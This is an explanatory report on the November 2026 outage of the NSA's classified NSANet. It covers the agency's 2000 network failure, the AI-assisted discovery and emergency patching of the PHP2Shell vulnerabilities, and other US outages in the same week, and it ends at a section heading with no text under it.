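# The outage of the NSA's classified internal network in November 2026

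## The NSA's internal network and its failure in January 2000

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. It was founded in 1952 and is based at Fort Meade, Maryland. NSA staff share classified information over an internal network called NSANet. In *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, Matishak (2026) reported that NSANet was disrupted for three days in November 2026, and that officials attributed this to patches for the programming language PHP. The agency had also lost its main computer network in January 2000, and it has since declassified much of what it learned about the causes.

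The NSA has two missions. The first, signals intelligence, is collecting and analyzing foreign communications and other electronic signals. The second, information assurance, which officials now usually call cybersecurity, is protecting national security systems. These are the government computers and links that carry classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. In an August 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General described the agency as leading the government's operations in both fields and enabling computer network operations, which include breaking into foreign systems.

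### NSANet and its neighbors

The US government runs several large networks, each with a maximum classification level for the information it carries. The user numbers below are rough estimates, useful only for a sense of scale.

| Network | Highest classification | Main users | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRNet | Sensitive but unclassified | US military | 4,000,000 |
| SIPRNet | Secret | US military, several departments and agencies | 500,000 |
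| JWICS | Top Secret/SCI | US intelligence agencies, some departments | 200,000 |
| NSANet | Top Secret/SCI | Signals intelligence agencies of five countries | 30,000 |

Top Secret is the highest of the three US classification levels. SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information, mostly material about intelligence sources and methods, which a person may see only with a further clearance for that compartment. NSANet and JWICS both carry information up to the Top Secret/SCI level. JWICS connects the US intelligence agencies, and the shared tools on it carry a marking that bars foreign nationals. NSANet connects the NSA with its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries, which are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

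Much of what the public knows about the contents of NSANet comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA's site in Hawaii, leaked in 2013. They describe e-mail, chat, an internal newsletter, a wiki called WikiInfo and a social networking tool, as well as databases of intercepted communications and the programs analysts use to search them. A failure of NSANet could therefore disrupt much more than office correspondence, depending on which parts fail.

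NSANet's separation from the internet is partly physical. An NSA desk may have one screen and keyboard with a switch that moves between physically separate networks, each with a colored label for its classification. Between sites, traffic has to cross cables and satellite links that outsiders might tap. Devices at each end encrypt it before it leaves the secure building, strongly enough that Top Secret traffic can travel over lines of a lower classification. The isolation is not complete, because the network has to take in intelligence from outside. One leaked NSA diagram shows data passing from hacked computers on the public internet, through two intermediate networks and a buffer zone, into the databases on NSANet.

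### Why an isolated network needs patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow, such as running their own commands or obtaining another user's files. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and patching means installing such changes on running systems. Usually someone has to restart the program or the whole machine before the patch takes effect. If the new code is incompatible with the older programs and settings around it, the machine may restart in a broken state or not at all.

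PHP is a programming language for web servers. When a reader requests a page, the server runs a PHP program that looks up the text, checks what the reader is allowed to see and assembles the page. This works without the internet, so a closed network can use PHP for its own search pages, directories and wikis. Intellipedia, the encyclopedia that the US intelligence agencies share on their own networks, runs on MediaWiki, which is written in PHP and also runs Wikipedia. Page addresses on the internal wiki of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, contained the file name "index.php". These examples do not prove that NSANet used PHP, but they make it unsurprising if it did.

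One reason to risk patching a server that no outsider can reach is that insiders can reach it. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from NSA systems, by the Department of Defense Inspector General's count. His case proves that the threat is real, but it is weaker evidence for patching. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he relied mostly on a system administrator's ordinary privileges, standard download tools and login details obtained from co-workers. Patches do little against someone with that access, but they matter more against the far larger number of employees who would need a software flaw to get at files outside their own work.

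The agency responded to the leak with 40 security measures. Defense Department auditors examined seven of them in 2016 and found that the NSA had fully implemented two and partly implemented two others. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges, and its technology for monitoring their activity was incomplete. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

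Malicious software can also enter NSANet with files carried on removable media, such as USB drives. Because people must move files between NSANet and other systems, the agency authorizes certain employees, whom it calls data transfer agents, to do so with such media. Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found that staff did not properly scan removable media for viruses. The 2016 auditors had also wanted the agency to reduce the number of data transfer agents, without success.

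Once an intruder controls one machine, the next step is to move to others that hold more information. Computers inside a closed network often accept connections from one another that they would refuse from outside, so an intruder could use any unpatched server on the inside to reach others. An organization that patched only its outer edge would be relying on nobody ever getting past it. That would be risky for the NSA, given the weaknesses found in its defenses. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) reports that an outside accounting firm rated the agency's information security program as not effective as of 31 May 2025. The firm made 13 findings, in five of the six areas it examined, and blamed managers who did not consistently enforce existing security policies. The rating covers the whole program and does not single out patching.

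Patching carries its own risks. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden installed a patch in June 2012 on a group of servers on the classified networks that supported NSA field sites. The patch appears to have been a Microsoft update, judging by the number in the subject line of the e-mails that followed. It was meant to fix a vulnerability, but it crashed the servers, and several NSA sites lost network access. A senior technical manager e-mailed several administrators to ask who was responsible, and was somewhat sarcastic about the failure to test the patch before loading it.

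Snowden and other critics reject the committee's conclusions, as The Intercept reported in *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). Much of the disagreement is about Snowden's motives and truthfulness. The committee based its account of the patch episode on an interview and the e-mails of the people involved, which is better evidence than it had for some of its other claims.

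### The failure of January 2000

On the evening of Monday, 24 January 2000, the computers at Fort Meade could no longer communicate with each other. Lieutenant General Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, put the start at about 6:30 p.m. in a note to staff a week later (Hayden 2000, *Message from the Director*). The agency's press statement gives 7 p.m. *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy* (Drogin 2000) reports that Hayden was at home watching television when he got the call.

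Satellites and listening posts kept collecting raw intercepts, but the agency's computers could no longer sift them and turn them into something analysts could read. The incoming data piled up in temporary storage. A blizzard had closed the offices for two days, so many employees learned of the failure only on Thursday, 27 January, when Hayden addressed the headquarters staff. He told them that the outage was itself an operational secret, because adversaries must not know that the agency could not process what it intercepted. The outage stayed secret until ABC News reported it on Saturday evening.

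Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. The press statement gave 72 hours, which would put the end on Thursday evening. Drogin reports that the system restarted early on Friday, 28 January, and Hayden wrote in his note that operations returned late that day. They probably use different end points, because service came back in stages. On the following Monday, Hayden still wrote only that "most" of the local networks for signals intelligence were fully working.

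Technicians at first misdiagnosed the fault and tried to fix the wrong problem, according to NSA's *Steering Committee Final Report*, which came from a spring 2000 review that drew on outside industry experts. The released text redacts what the technicians suspected. The network eventually had to be partly rebuilt, and suppliers sent emergency shipments of equipment. According to The Washington Times (2016), which drew on Hayden's memoirs, technicians shut down every node on the network and brought the systems back in an order that the agency had worked out for the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000. While the network was down, they also installed pending upgrades and better processors and changed the network's logical layout.

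Meanwhile, other parts of the NSA's system took over some of the load, and the agency asked its British counterparts to help analyze the backlog, according to *Power Outages Hit U.S. Security Agency* in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer. The repair took thousands of working hours and cost $1.5 million. The agency said publicly that no significant intelligence had been lost. Internally, Hayden was a little more cautious, saying that very little data was lost.

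### What the agency found

The fullest account of the causes is the NSA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Network Outage* (2000), which an internal team finished on 4 February, a week after service returned. The team included people who had helped repair the network and people who depended on it. The agency released the eleven-page report in January 2012 with many passages blacked out, including the network's name. The network may have been NSANet or the backbone beneath it at Fort Meade, but the text does not confirm either.

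It also does not identify a single trigger. Hayden wrote of a "software anomaly", and told Drogin that it had struck a complex network running near capacity. *NSA confirms 'serious computer problem'* (Government Executive, 2000) cites a Washington Post source who described a system overload. These accounts are compatible, but they describe symptoms more than causes, and the steering committee was still waiting for an explanation in the spring.

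A first examination, in the week after the crash, found no evidence of deliberate or malicious activity, and officials also reported no sign of a Y2K fault. An examination that early could not rule out a skilled intruder, but the team could explain the failure without one. It judged the technology, the suppliers' equipment and the planned architecture to be sound, but concluded that the NSA was failing to put that architecture into practice. It attributed this to problems with resources, management and the agency's ability to "implement, maintain, and manage a very complex and large network".

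The team ranked seven root causes. The first was a lack of money and skilled staff, as the agency had shrunk without giving up any of its tasks. The second was inaction by managers, who had heard most of the findings before. A survey by the inspector general had described similar problems by March 1999, and an internal review had recommended upgrades on 22 December 1999, about a month before the crash. The team wrote that in many cases managers were ignoring the advice of their own technical experts. Divided responsibility ranked lower. One part of the agency ran the backbone, others ran "their" user networks, and no senior manager was responsible for the whole network.

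Among its smaller observations, the team noted that the NSA took too long to test new versions of software. The team thought urgent upgrades should take precedence over keeping the network up, with scheduled downtime where necessary, until the network was robust enough for technicians to upgrade it without users noticing. Nobody in the released text blamed the crash on a patch; the complaint was that necessary changes had not been made.

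The steering committee agreed about the warnings and the divided authority, but not about the order of causes. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had requested its review on 3 February. The committee considered management the fundamental problem, and the industry reviewers remarked on the agency's tendency "to attribute every problem to a lack of resources". They compared the NSA to a car owner too busy to have the oil changed, which is harmless for a few days but damaging over a year or two. Both groups had an interest in their conclusions. People who run a network have reason to ask for a larger budget, and the industry experts were advising an agency that was deciding whether to hand its computing to industry. The findings they share are therefore the most reliable. Porter Goss, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, also told The Baltimore Sun (2000) that people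 had seen the failure coming, and said that the equipment was ordinary commercial equipment.

Hayden had begun reorganizing the agency before the crash, and the response to the crash became part of that effort. The agency planned to merge its scattered computing functions into one organization by 1 March 2000, with a single manager responsible for networks from design to maintenance. It set up a separate group to control changes to the network's configuration, including how much testing commercial software should get. The agency was due to decide on outsourcing that June, which led to Groundbreaker, a ten-year, $2 billion contract under which Computer Sciences Corporation supplied information technology for systems outside the core intelligence mission, as Route Fifty reported in *NSA has three-pronged systems plan* (2003). The industry reviewers had cautioned that merging the computing staff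 would not be enough by itself, and that they could not tell whether the new organization would make anyone more accountable.

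## The PHP flaws found with AI, August to October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities in the language, listed in the public catalog of software flaws as CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. The pair is nicknamed PHP2Shell (a shell is a program in which a user types commands to a computer). Security researchers had worked out, with the help of AI models, how an attacker could use the vulnerabilities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later linked the NSANet outage to the patching of PHP.

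### What the flaws allowed

An attacker using PHP2Shell could run commands on a web server without logging in. Jacobson explained in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (2026) that this could give the attacker the data behind a website and control of the site. The flaws were in PHP itself, so even a website whose own code was faultless was at risk.

Both flaws arise when a request fails badly. A PHP server handles visitors' requests one after another, and between them it has to clear whatever the last request left in memory. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, gives the most detailed account of how this failed and how it was repaired in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In the first flaw, a request that ran out of memory at a particular moment could leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP later treated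 as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request. A program that relies on stale memory often just crashes, but a skilled attacker can sometimes influence what that memory holds and so take control of the program.

The flaws were serious because nearly every request passes through the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors. They were also hard to fix, because many third-party add-ons depend on the same code.

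Researchers at the security firm Wiz demonstrated the danger on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three common systems for building websites. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) describes four exploitable bugs grouped under the two catalog numbers, with a severity of up to 9.2 out of 10. Some of the bugs let an outsider read a server's memory, which may contain passwords and login tokens from other people's requests. At least one affected every PHP version of the past decade.

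According to Wiz, 70% of the world's websites use PHP. Attackers could probably have taken over fewer servers than this figure suggests, since the PHP Foundation wrote that the attacks work "under the right conditions". The most dramatic descriptions came from organizations that had helped find the flaws. Wiz ranked them among the most severe "arguably in software history", and OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", as Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026). But the PHP Foundation, for which the flaws were an embarrassment, also told everyone running PHP to update at once.

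### A known problem without a known attack

People had come across the weakness well before 2026. *php2shell* (2026), by the security firm Calif, traces the story back to 2004. That year Stefan Esser, whom the firm counts as one of its own researchers, found a PHP vulnerability connected with memory limits and thought the attack too dangerous to publish. In 2020 a user told the PHP project that the software could run out of memory and then fail to clean up its temporary files, but little came of the report.

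The problem surfaced again in 2024, when the French security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years. While fixing one of the issues from that audit, a PHP developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of what became CVE-2026-109618. The developers suspected an attacker might be able to use it, but they found no concrete way to do so and prioritized other issues with clear consequences.

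The PHP security team worked out several competing fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required the makers of many separate extensions to change their code. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources. The team has since begun to move to majority decisions. The delay resembles the NSA's before January 2000, when managers knew of the network's problems but put off the upgrades.

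Calif began a new audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that brings security researchers together with the maintainers of widely used free software. Calif's researchers did not expect to find anything critical, because they believed every AI lab had already examined PHP thoroughly. But by 1 August they had enough pieces to take over a server running WordPress. They kept looking for better variants and found two more, which gave them more reliable attacks.

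The PHP Foundation dates the reports as follows.

| Date (2026) | Who reported | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif | A way to take over a server, with the same root cause as the 2024 memory problem |
| 11 August | OpenAI | The same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz | Further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI | Further ways to attack |

The Foundation describes OpenAI's first report as independent of Calif's, but it may have been less independent than that, because Calif's audit was part of a program that OpenAI ran and the two reports arrived on the same day. Wiz's work is better evidence that several groups could now find such attacks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz with discovering both vulnerabilities independently, even though OpenAI had a competing claim to the discovery.

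### What the AI did and what people did

AI deserves only part of the credit that many headlines gave it for finding PHP2Shell. A person had noticed the memory problem two years earlier, but the PHP team lacked a working attack to prove that it was dangerous. The AI models seem to have made the most difference in producing one.

OpenAI writes that Calif identified the critical flaw using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In Calif's own account, people played a large part. The firm picked PHP as a target, and its researchers got their result after "asking the right questions" about Esser's earlier findings, so a person's memory of a vulnerability from 2004 helped to steer the model. AI without that steering had apparently not been enough. Earlier in 2026 the PHP Foundation had helped to scan PHP with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, yet the developers learned of a working attack only in August.

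The Wiz researchers are more specific about what AI added. An attacker had to chain several flaws together, then adapt the attack to each target's memory layout by repeated testing and debugging. They thought this was at the edge of what human researchers could practically do. With help from frontier models, they developed and adapted working attacks on several applications within hours. They do not claim that a model did this alone.

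AI's share of the credit is hard to measure, because nobody knows how far the same researchers would have got without it. OpenAI also sells the model, and Wiz and Calif sell security work. Still, the timing is evidence that AI played a large role. PHP's developers looked for a way to exploit the problem in 2024 and found none, while Calif had its first attack in about two days and delivered a report in twelve. Calif may have been fast partly because its team was small, expert and looking for exactly this kind of flaw.

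People did most of the repair work, and OpenAI acknowledges that PHP's maintainers led it. According to the PHP Foundation, AI helps the security team check reports and group those with a common cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. One of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict.

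AI has also added to their workload. According to the PHP Foundation, the team published 15 vulnerabilities from 1 July to mid-October. It also had to deal with over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something the team could not reproduce. From 11 August the memory problem was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation, and eventually they worked through weekends and around the clock. The patch still took ten weeks. OpenAI said this was because the task was complex and required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

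### Coordinated disclosure and the leak

The researchers and the PHP team kept the flaws secret during those ten weeks, following the usual practice, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, and the two sides agree on a date to publish it. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, a promise not to reveal it. On the agreed date, the maintainers publish the patch and the warning together.

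The two are published together because a patch reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack servers that still run the old version. Users therefore need to hear of the patch as soon as attackers can, preferably with some protection already in place. For PHP2Shell, OpenAI assembled a coalition that included security companies and government cybersecurity agencies. Wiz thanked nine companies by name, among them Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, for helping to prepare guidance and stopgap defenses for customers who could not patch immediately.

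Telling more organizations about a flaw before it is made public can protect more users, but it also increases the risk of a leak. OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, based on the PHP case. The plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, as Zorz reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

The embargo broke on Tuesday, 20 October. According to the PHP Foundation, the two catalog numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) identifies the first public mention as a post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The user cited a "reliable source" for an announcement about PHP on 22 October. The post later disappeared, but by then screenshots had spread on social media, and the security firm watchTowr had confirmed that the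 flaws were real.

The user later admitted to breaking the embargo by accident, without knowing of any restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo before the patches were out (Gooding 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). These may have been separate lapses.

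Accounts also differ on how early the leak was. The Foundation puts it two days before the planned release, while Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, puts it one day before. The Foundation's count fits better with the planned date of Thursday, 22 October. The actual release came one day after the leak.

Attackers could learn from the forum post that PHP had two severe flaws and when the announcement would come. A related post on X said the flaws reportedly affected every version from PHP 5 onward. A capable person could use such hints to decide where to look, and Wiz's experience suggests that AI has shortened the rest of the work. The PHP team decided not to wait until Thursday.

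### The releases of 21 October and the first attacks

The team released four new versions on Wednesday, 21 October: PHP 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35, one for each branch of the language it still supported. Daniel Scherzer, one of the developers, submitted the final code at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency gave the release time as 13:40 UTC. Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared versions that server owners could install directly, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

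According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many owners still spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had reached their servers. A purchased product can contain PHP without the buyer knowing, and the buyer then has to wait for the product's maker to supply a patch.

InfoQ reports that Amazon, which runs a large cloud computing business, recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. That would be 17 October, three days before the leak on the forum, so the leak cannot have prompted it. Someone had either found the flaws separately or heard about them from inside the embargo. OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did may still be true of August, but by mid-October at least one attacker knew about them too.

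*Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported on the day of the release that a working attack had already appeared online. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. These reports can all be true, because an attempt may fail and CISA could report only what it had seen by then. OffSeq, a site that collects security notices, later listed confirmed attacks, including break-ins to devices from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and estimated that millions of servers were still vulnerable.

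On 21 October, operators around the world, including government agencies and media companies, deliberately took websites offline, and several European governments disconnected servers. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, pointed out that this downtime was a precaution and does not show that anyone had hacked the sites. Similarly, an outage that coincides with a well-known flaw does not by itself show that anyone exploited the flaw.

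### The NSA's advisory

The NSA published its own advisory on the day of the release. NSA (2026) judged that attackers were likely to exploit the flaws, and called the risks serious enough "to require immediate patching across United States Government departments and agencies". The advisory set no deadline and did not mention the networks of the NSA, which is itself part of one of those departments.

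The NSA advised organizations to first list the hardware and services that relied on vulnerable versions of PHP, then install patches from PHP and the makers of other products as they came out. It also advised them to keep more detailed logs and replace versions too old to patch. If they could not update a system immediately, the NSA recommended taking it offline until they had dealt with the flaws. Following this advice could therefore cause a deliberate outage without any attack.

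Most of the advisory concerned internet-facing systems, and NSANet is not on the internet. But the agency also warned that attackers could use the flaws to "move deeper into a network", which is the main reason to patch servers on a closed network. It expected the work to continue for weeks as other companies finished their own patches. PHP patching at the NSA in mid-November would fit that expectation, but the advisory is not evidence that it happened.

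Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise told organizations to prepare to update immediately, in NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP*.

### The flaws that followed

On 23 October, two days after the emergency release, details of another PHP flaw, CVE-2026-115560, became public. It too could let an attacker run commands on a server, and The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the forum, carried a warning that no patch existed. PHP's developers did not rush one out. According to OffSeq, this was probably because the flaw affects only servers with an unusual configuration, so it could wait for a regular release.

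After nearly four weeks, the patch was still not out on the morning of 19 November, as Arghire reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Later that day PHP released security updates for seven critical vulnerabilities. One of them existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell had been incomplete, according to Arghire in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Wiz had been too optimistic in October when it wrote that this fix removed the problem at its core, along with every variant. Owners who had patched their servers promptly in October needed to patch them again.

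The release dates limit which PHP updates the NSA could have been installing when NSANet went down on 17 November. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists versions 8.5.13, 8.4.28 and 8.3.37 under 19 November, two days after the outage began. They could not have started it unless the agency had received them early under an embargo, for which there is no public evidence. Their numbers directly follow those of the 21 October releases, so PHP seems to have published nothing else for the three branches in between.

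If staff were patching PHP on 17 November, they were most likely installing the October versions, which were almost four weeks old, or patches from other companies whose products contain PHP. OffSeq also mentions a later patch for a related flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. A delay of almost four weeks is not surprising on a large classified network, even though the NSA had called the PHP patch urgent. Staff have to find every copy of the software and carry the new versions in from outside, and they should test them first.

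## Other outages in the United States, 12 to 17 November 2026

NSANet went down at the end of a week of other outages in the United States. Between Thursday, 12 November and Tuesday, 17 November, failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple disrupted email, flights, payments and online stores. The Associated Press' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) presented the NSA's outage as one of a series. Jay Clayton suggested that patching had caused the outages in general, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). The operators gave more varied explanations.

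### Microsoft, 12 and 13 November

At 16:20 UTC on Thursday, 11:20 a.m. in Washington, customers began losing access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. Most users could not open their mailboxes on a computer, a phone or the web. Other Microsoft 365 services, including SharePoint and the AI assistant Copilot, also had problems, mostly in the parts that rely on Exchange. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on Friday, just under 24 hours after it began, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report.

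The Microsoft 365 outage hit 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Businesses, governments, schools and health care providers reported trouble communicating.

Microsoft traced the failure to a fix it had made in July to the version of Windows that runs on its gateway servers, through which connections to Exchange Online and many other services pass. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, but it contained a defect that made newer servers with many processor cores lock up under heavy load. Microsoft missed the defect because it had tested the fix on less powerful machines and with different traffic (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

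On 12 November the load became heavy enough for the defect to cause an outage. About 15 hours earlier, Microsoft's systems had automatically moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the gateways that Exchange used. Part of the server capacity was unavailable, and use during US business hours was reaching its peak. Microsoft wrote in its *Post Incident Report* (2026) that these conditions were within normal limits, even in combination, and would have been harmless without the defect.

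Microsoft's explanation for the missing capacity seems to have changed. Office Watch, working from the preliminary report of 15 November, wrote that nearly 14% of capacity was missing because of an unrelated fault the day before. Microsoft attributed the loss to planned maintenance in its final report five days later. The change makes little difference to the main cause, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on explanations from the first few days after an outage.

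Once some servers locked up, an automatic safeguard moved their traffic to the healthy ones, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. At 07:20 UTC on Friday, engineers began restoring the earlier code, then brought the servers back in batches.

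Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, apologized publicly on 16 November and gave much the same explanation, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that the company also denied that AI had caused the outage. Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red" over the failure, according to Hale's *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* (2026).

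The July fix was a failed change, meaning a patch, upgrade or setting that disrupts the system it was meant to improve. Microsoft did not describe it as a security patch. It cannot have been a patch for PHP2Shell, because Microsoft installed it about three months before those patches existed. An outage can also start long after someone introduces its cause, as happened here.

### The nationwide ground stop, 13 November

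The network of the FAA, which runs air traffic control in the United States, became unstable about four hours after Microsoft's outage ended. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, the instability spread across 17 of the agency's 22 en route centers, which guide aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, which keeps departing flights on the ground, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. These times are from Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The ground stop was the first nationwide one since January 2023 and only the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

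The FAA said that heavy data traffic had destabilized its aging equipment. It recorded roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Its early findings pointed to a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its network contractor L3Harris was putting in a new router, and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The instability ended after the contractor blocked the two sites. The agency found no indication of a cyberattack and had ordered the ground stop as a precaution, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026).

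Estimates of the disruption to flights vary widely. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights and cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) gives nearly 10,000 cancellations, and *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) gives nearly 20,000. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports more than 18,000 flight disruptions over three days, affecting 1.5 million passengers. Some of the gap probably comes from counting different days or including delays.

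The explanation shifted over the following weeks. On the day of the outage, unnamed sources said that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage (CBS News, 2026, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). The next day, Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). But he also said that an error by the contractor might have been the cause.

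The FAA said the flooding began in Juniper routers. It switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, replied that the device had worked as the installer configured it.

L3Harris gave a fuller account on 30 November, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch of one telecom circuit from copper wire to fiber had made the problem worse. The result was a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer for a software change as a lasting fix. According to Burke, HPE says it is not that manufacturer.

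L3Harris and HPE each have a reason to place the fault elsewhere, and Duffy, who is seeking $50 billion to upgrade air traffic control, has a reason to stress the age of the network. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry had told The Washington Post that investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

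The parties agree that the trouble arose while L3Harris was modernizing the network, and none of them has blamed a security patch. The FAA had a similar problem in 2009, when an outage delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced that outage to a router that a technician from Harris had misconfigured. Harris later merged with another company to form L3Harris.

### JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines, 16 November

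On Monday thousands of customers reported trouble reaching their online accounts at several large US banks and the payment service Zelle. The problem seems to have started at JPMorgan Chase, which said that it had "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", meaning equipment on its own sites, and that it was "not cyber-related". Its spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, said that other banks were affected only in transactions with Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*).

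The other companies' statements support this. U.S. Bank said the problem had not directly affected its systems, but that customers sending or receiving Zelle payments might see delays. Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational. A customer whose payment to a Chase account stalled could easily have blamed their own bank or Zelle, which would help explain why the outage looked like a failure of the whole banking system.

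Chase told the Free Press Journal that transactions were back to normal by Monday evening and that customers had access to their accounts and money throughout (*JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*). The claim about access is hard to reconcile with the complaints, unless the bank meant that customers always had at least one way to reach their accounts. Chase did not say how many customers were affected. It also did not say how long the bug had existed, so it could have been an old flaw or one introduced by a recent update.

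United's outage came later the same day. The airline held departing flights and resolved the problem about an hour and 40 minutes after pilots first reported it to air traffic controllers, according to ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026). The outage did not affect flights already in the air or United Express, the airline's regional network. Xinhua's *United Airlines says technology outage delaying flights across network resolved* (2026) reports 688 delayed flights, or 21% of United's operations, though some had other causes.

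Pilots told controllers that the fault was in a system that helps pilots determine an aircraft's final weight, which they need to check that it can take off safely. The pilots' union described a wider problem that included crew communications and messaging. The FAA said that the outage began within United's systems and did not involve FAA equipment.

United saw no indication of a cybersecurity problem but did not give a cause. It had grounded planes in August 2025 when Unimatic, a system that supplies flight information for its weight calculations, failed for several hours, delaying more than 1,000 flights. United would not say whether Unimatic had failed again.

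### Apple, 17 November

Apple's services failed on Tuesday, the day that NSANet went down. The tracking site Downdetector received thousands of user complaints shortly after noon Eastern time, according to Raw Story's *Apple services suddenly crash in 'massive' outage* (2026). The outage also affected Apple's offices and stores, where employees could not ring up sales. On its status page, Apple acknowledged full outages of Apple Music, the App Store and the AppleCare support service, as well as problems signing in to iCloud.

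Apple said that "an internal update caused some outages this morning" (Ott, *Apple updates effort to restore services*, 2026) and ruled out a cyberattack (Reuters, *Apple works to restore services after outage caused by internal update*, 2026). By the end of the day, its status page listed everything as working again (CBS News, *Apple restores services after internal update caused outages*, 2026). Apple did not explain what the update was for.

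Marriott, the largest US hotel operator, had a smaller failure at about the same time. It said it had resolved a "technical issue" with signing in to its website and app and had found no sign of a cybersecurity problem.

### The stated causes compared

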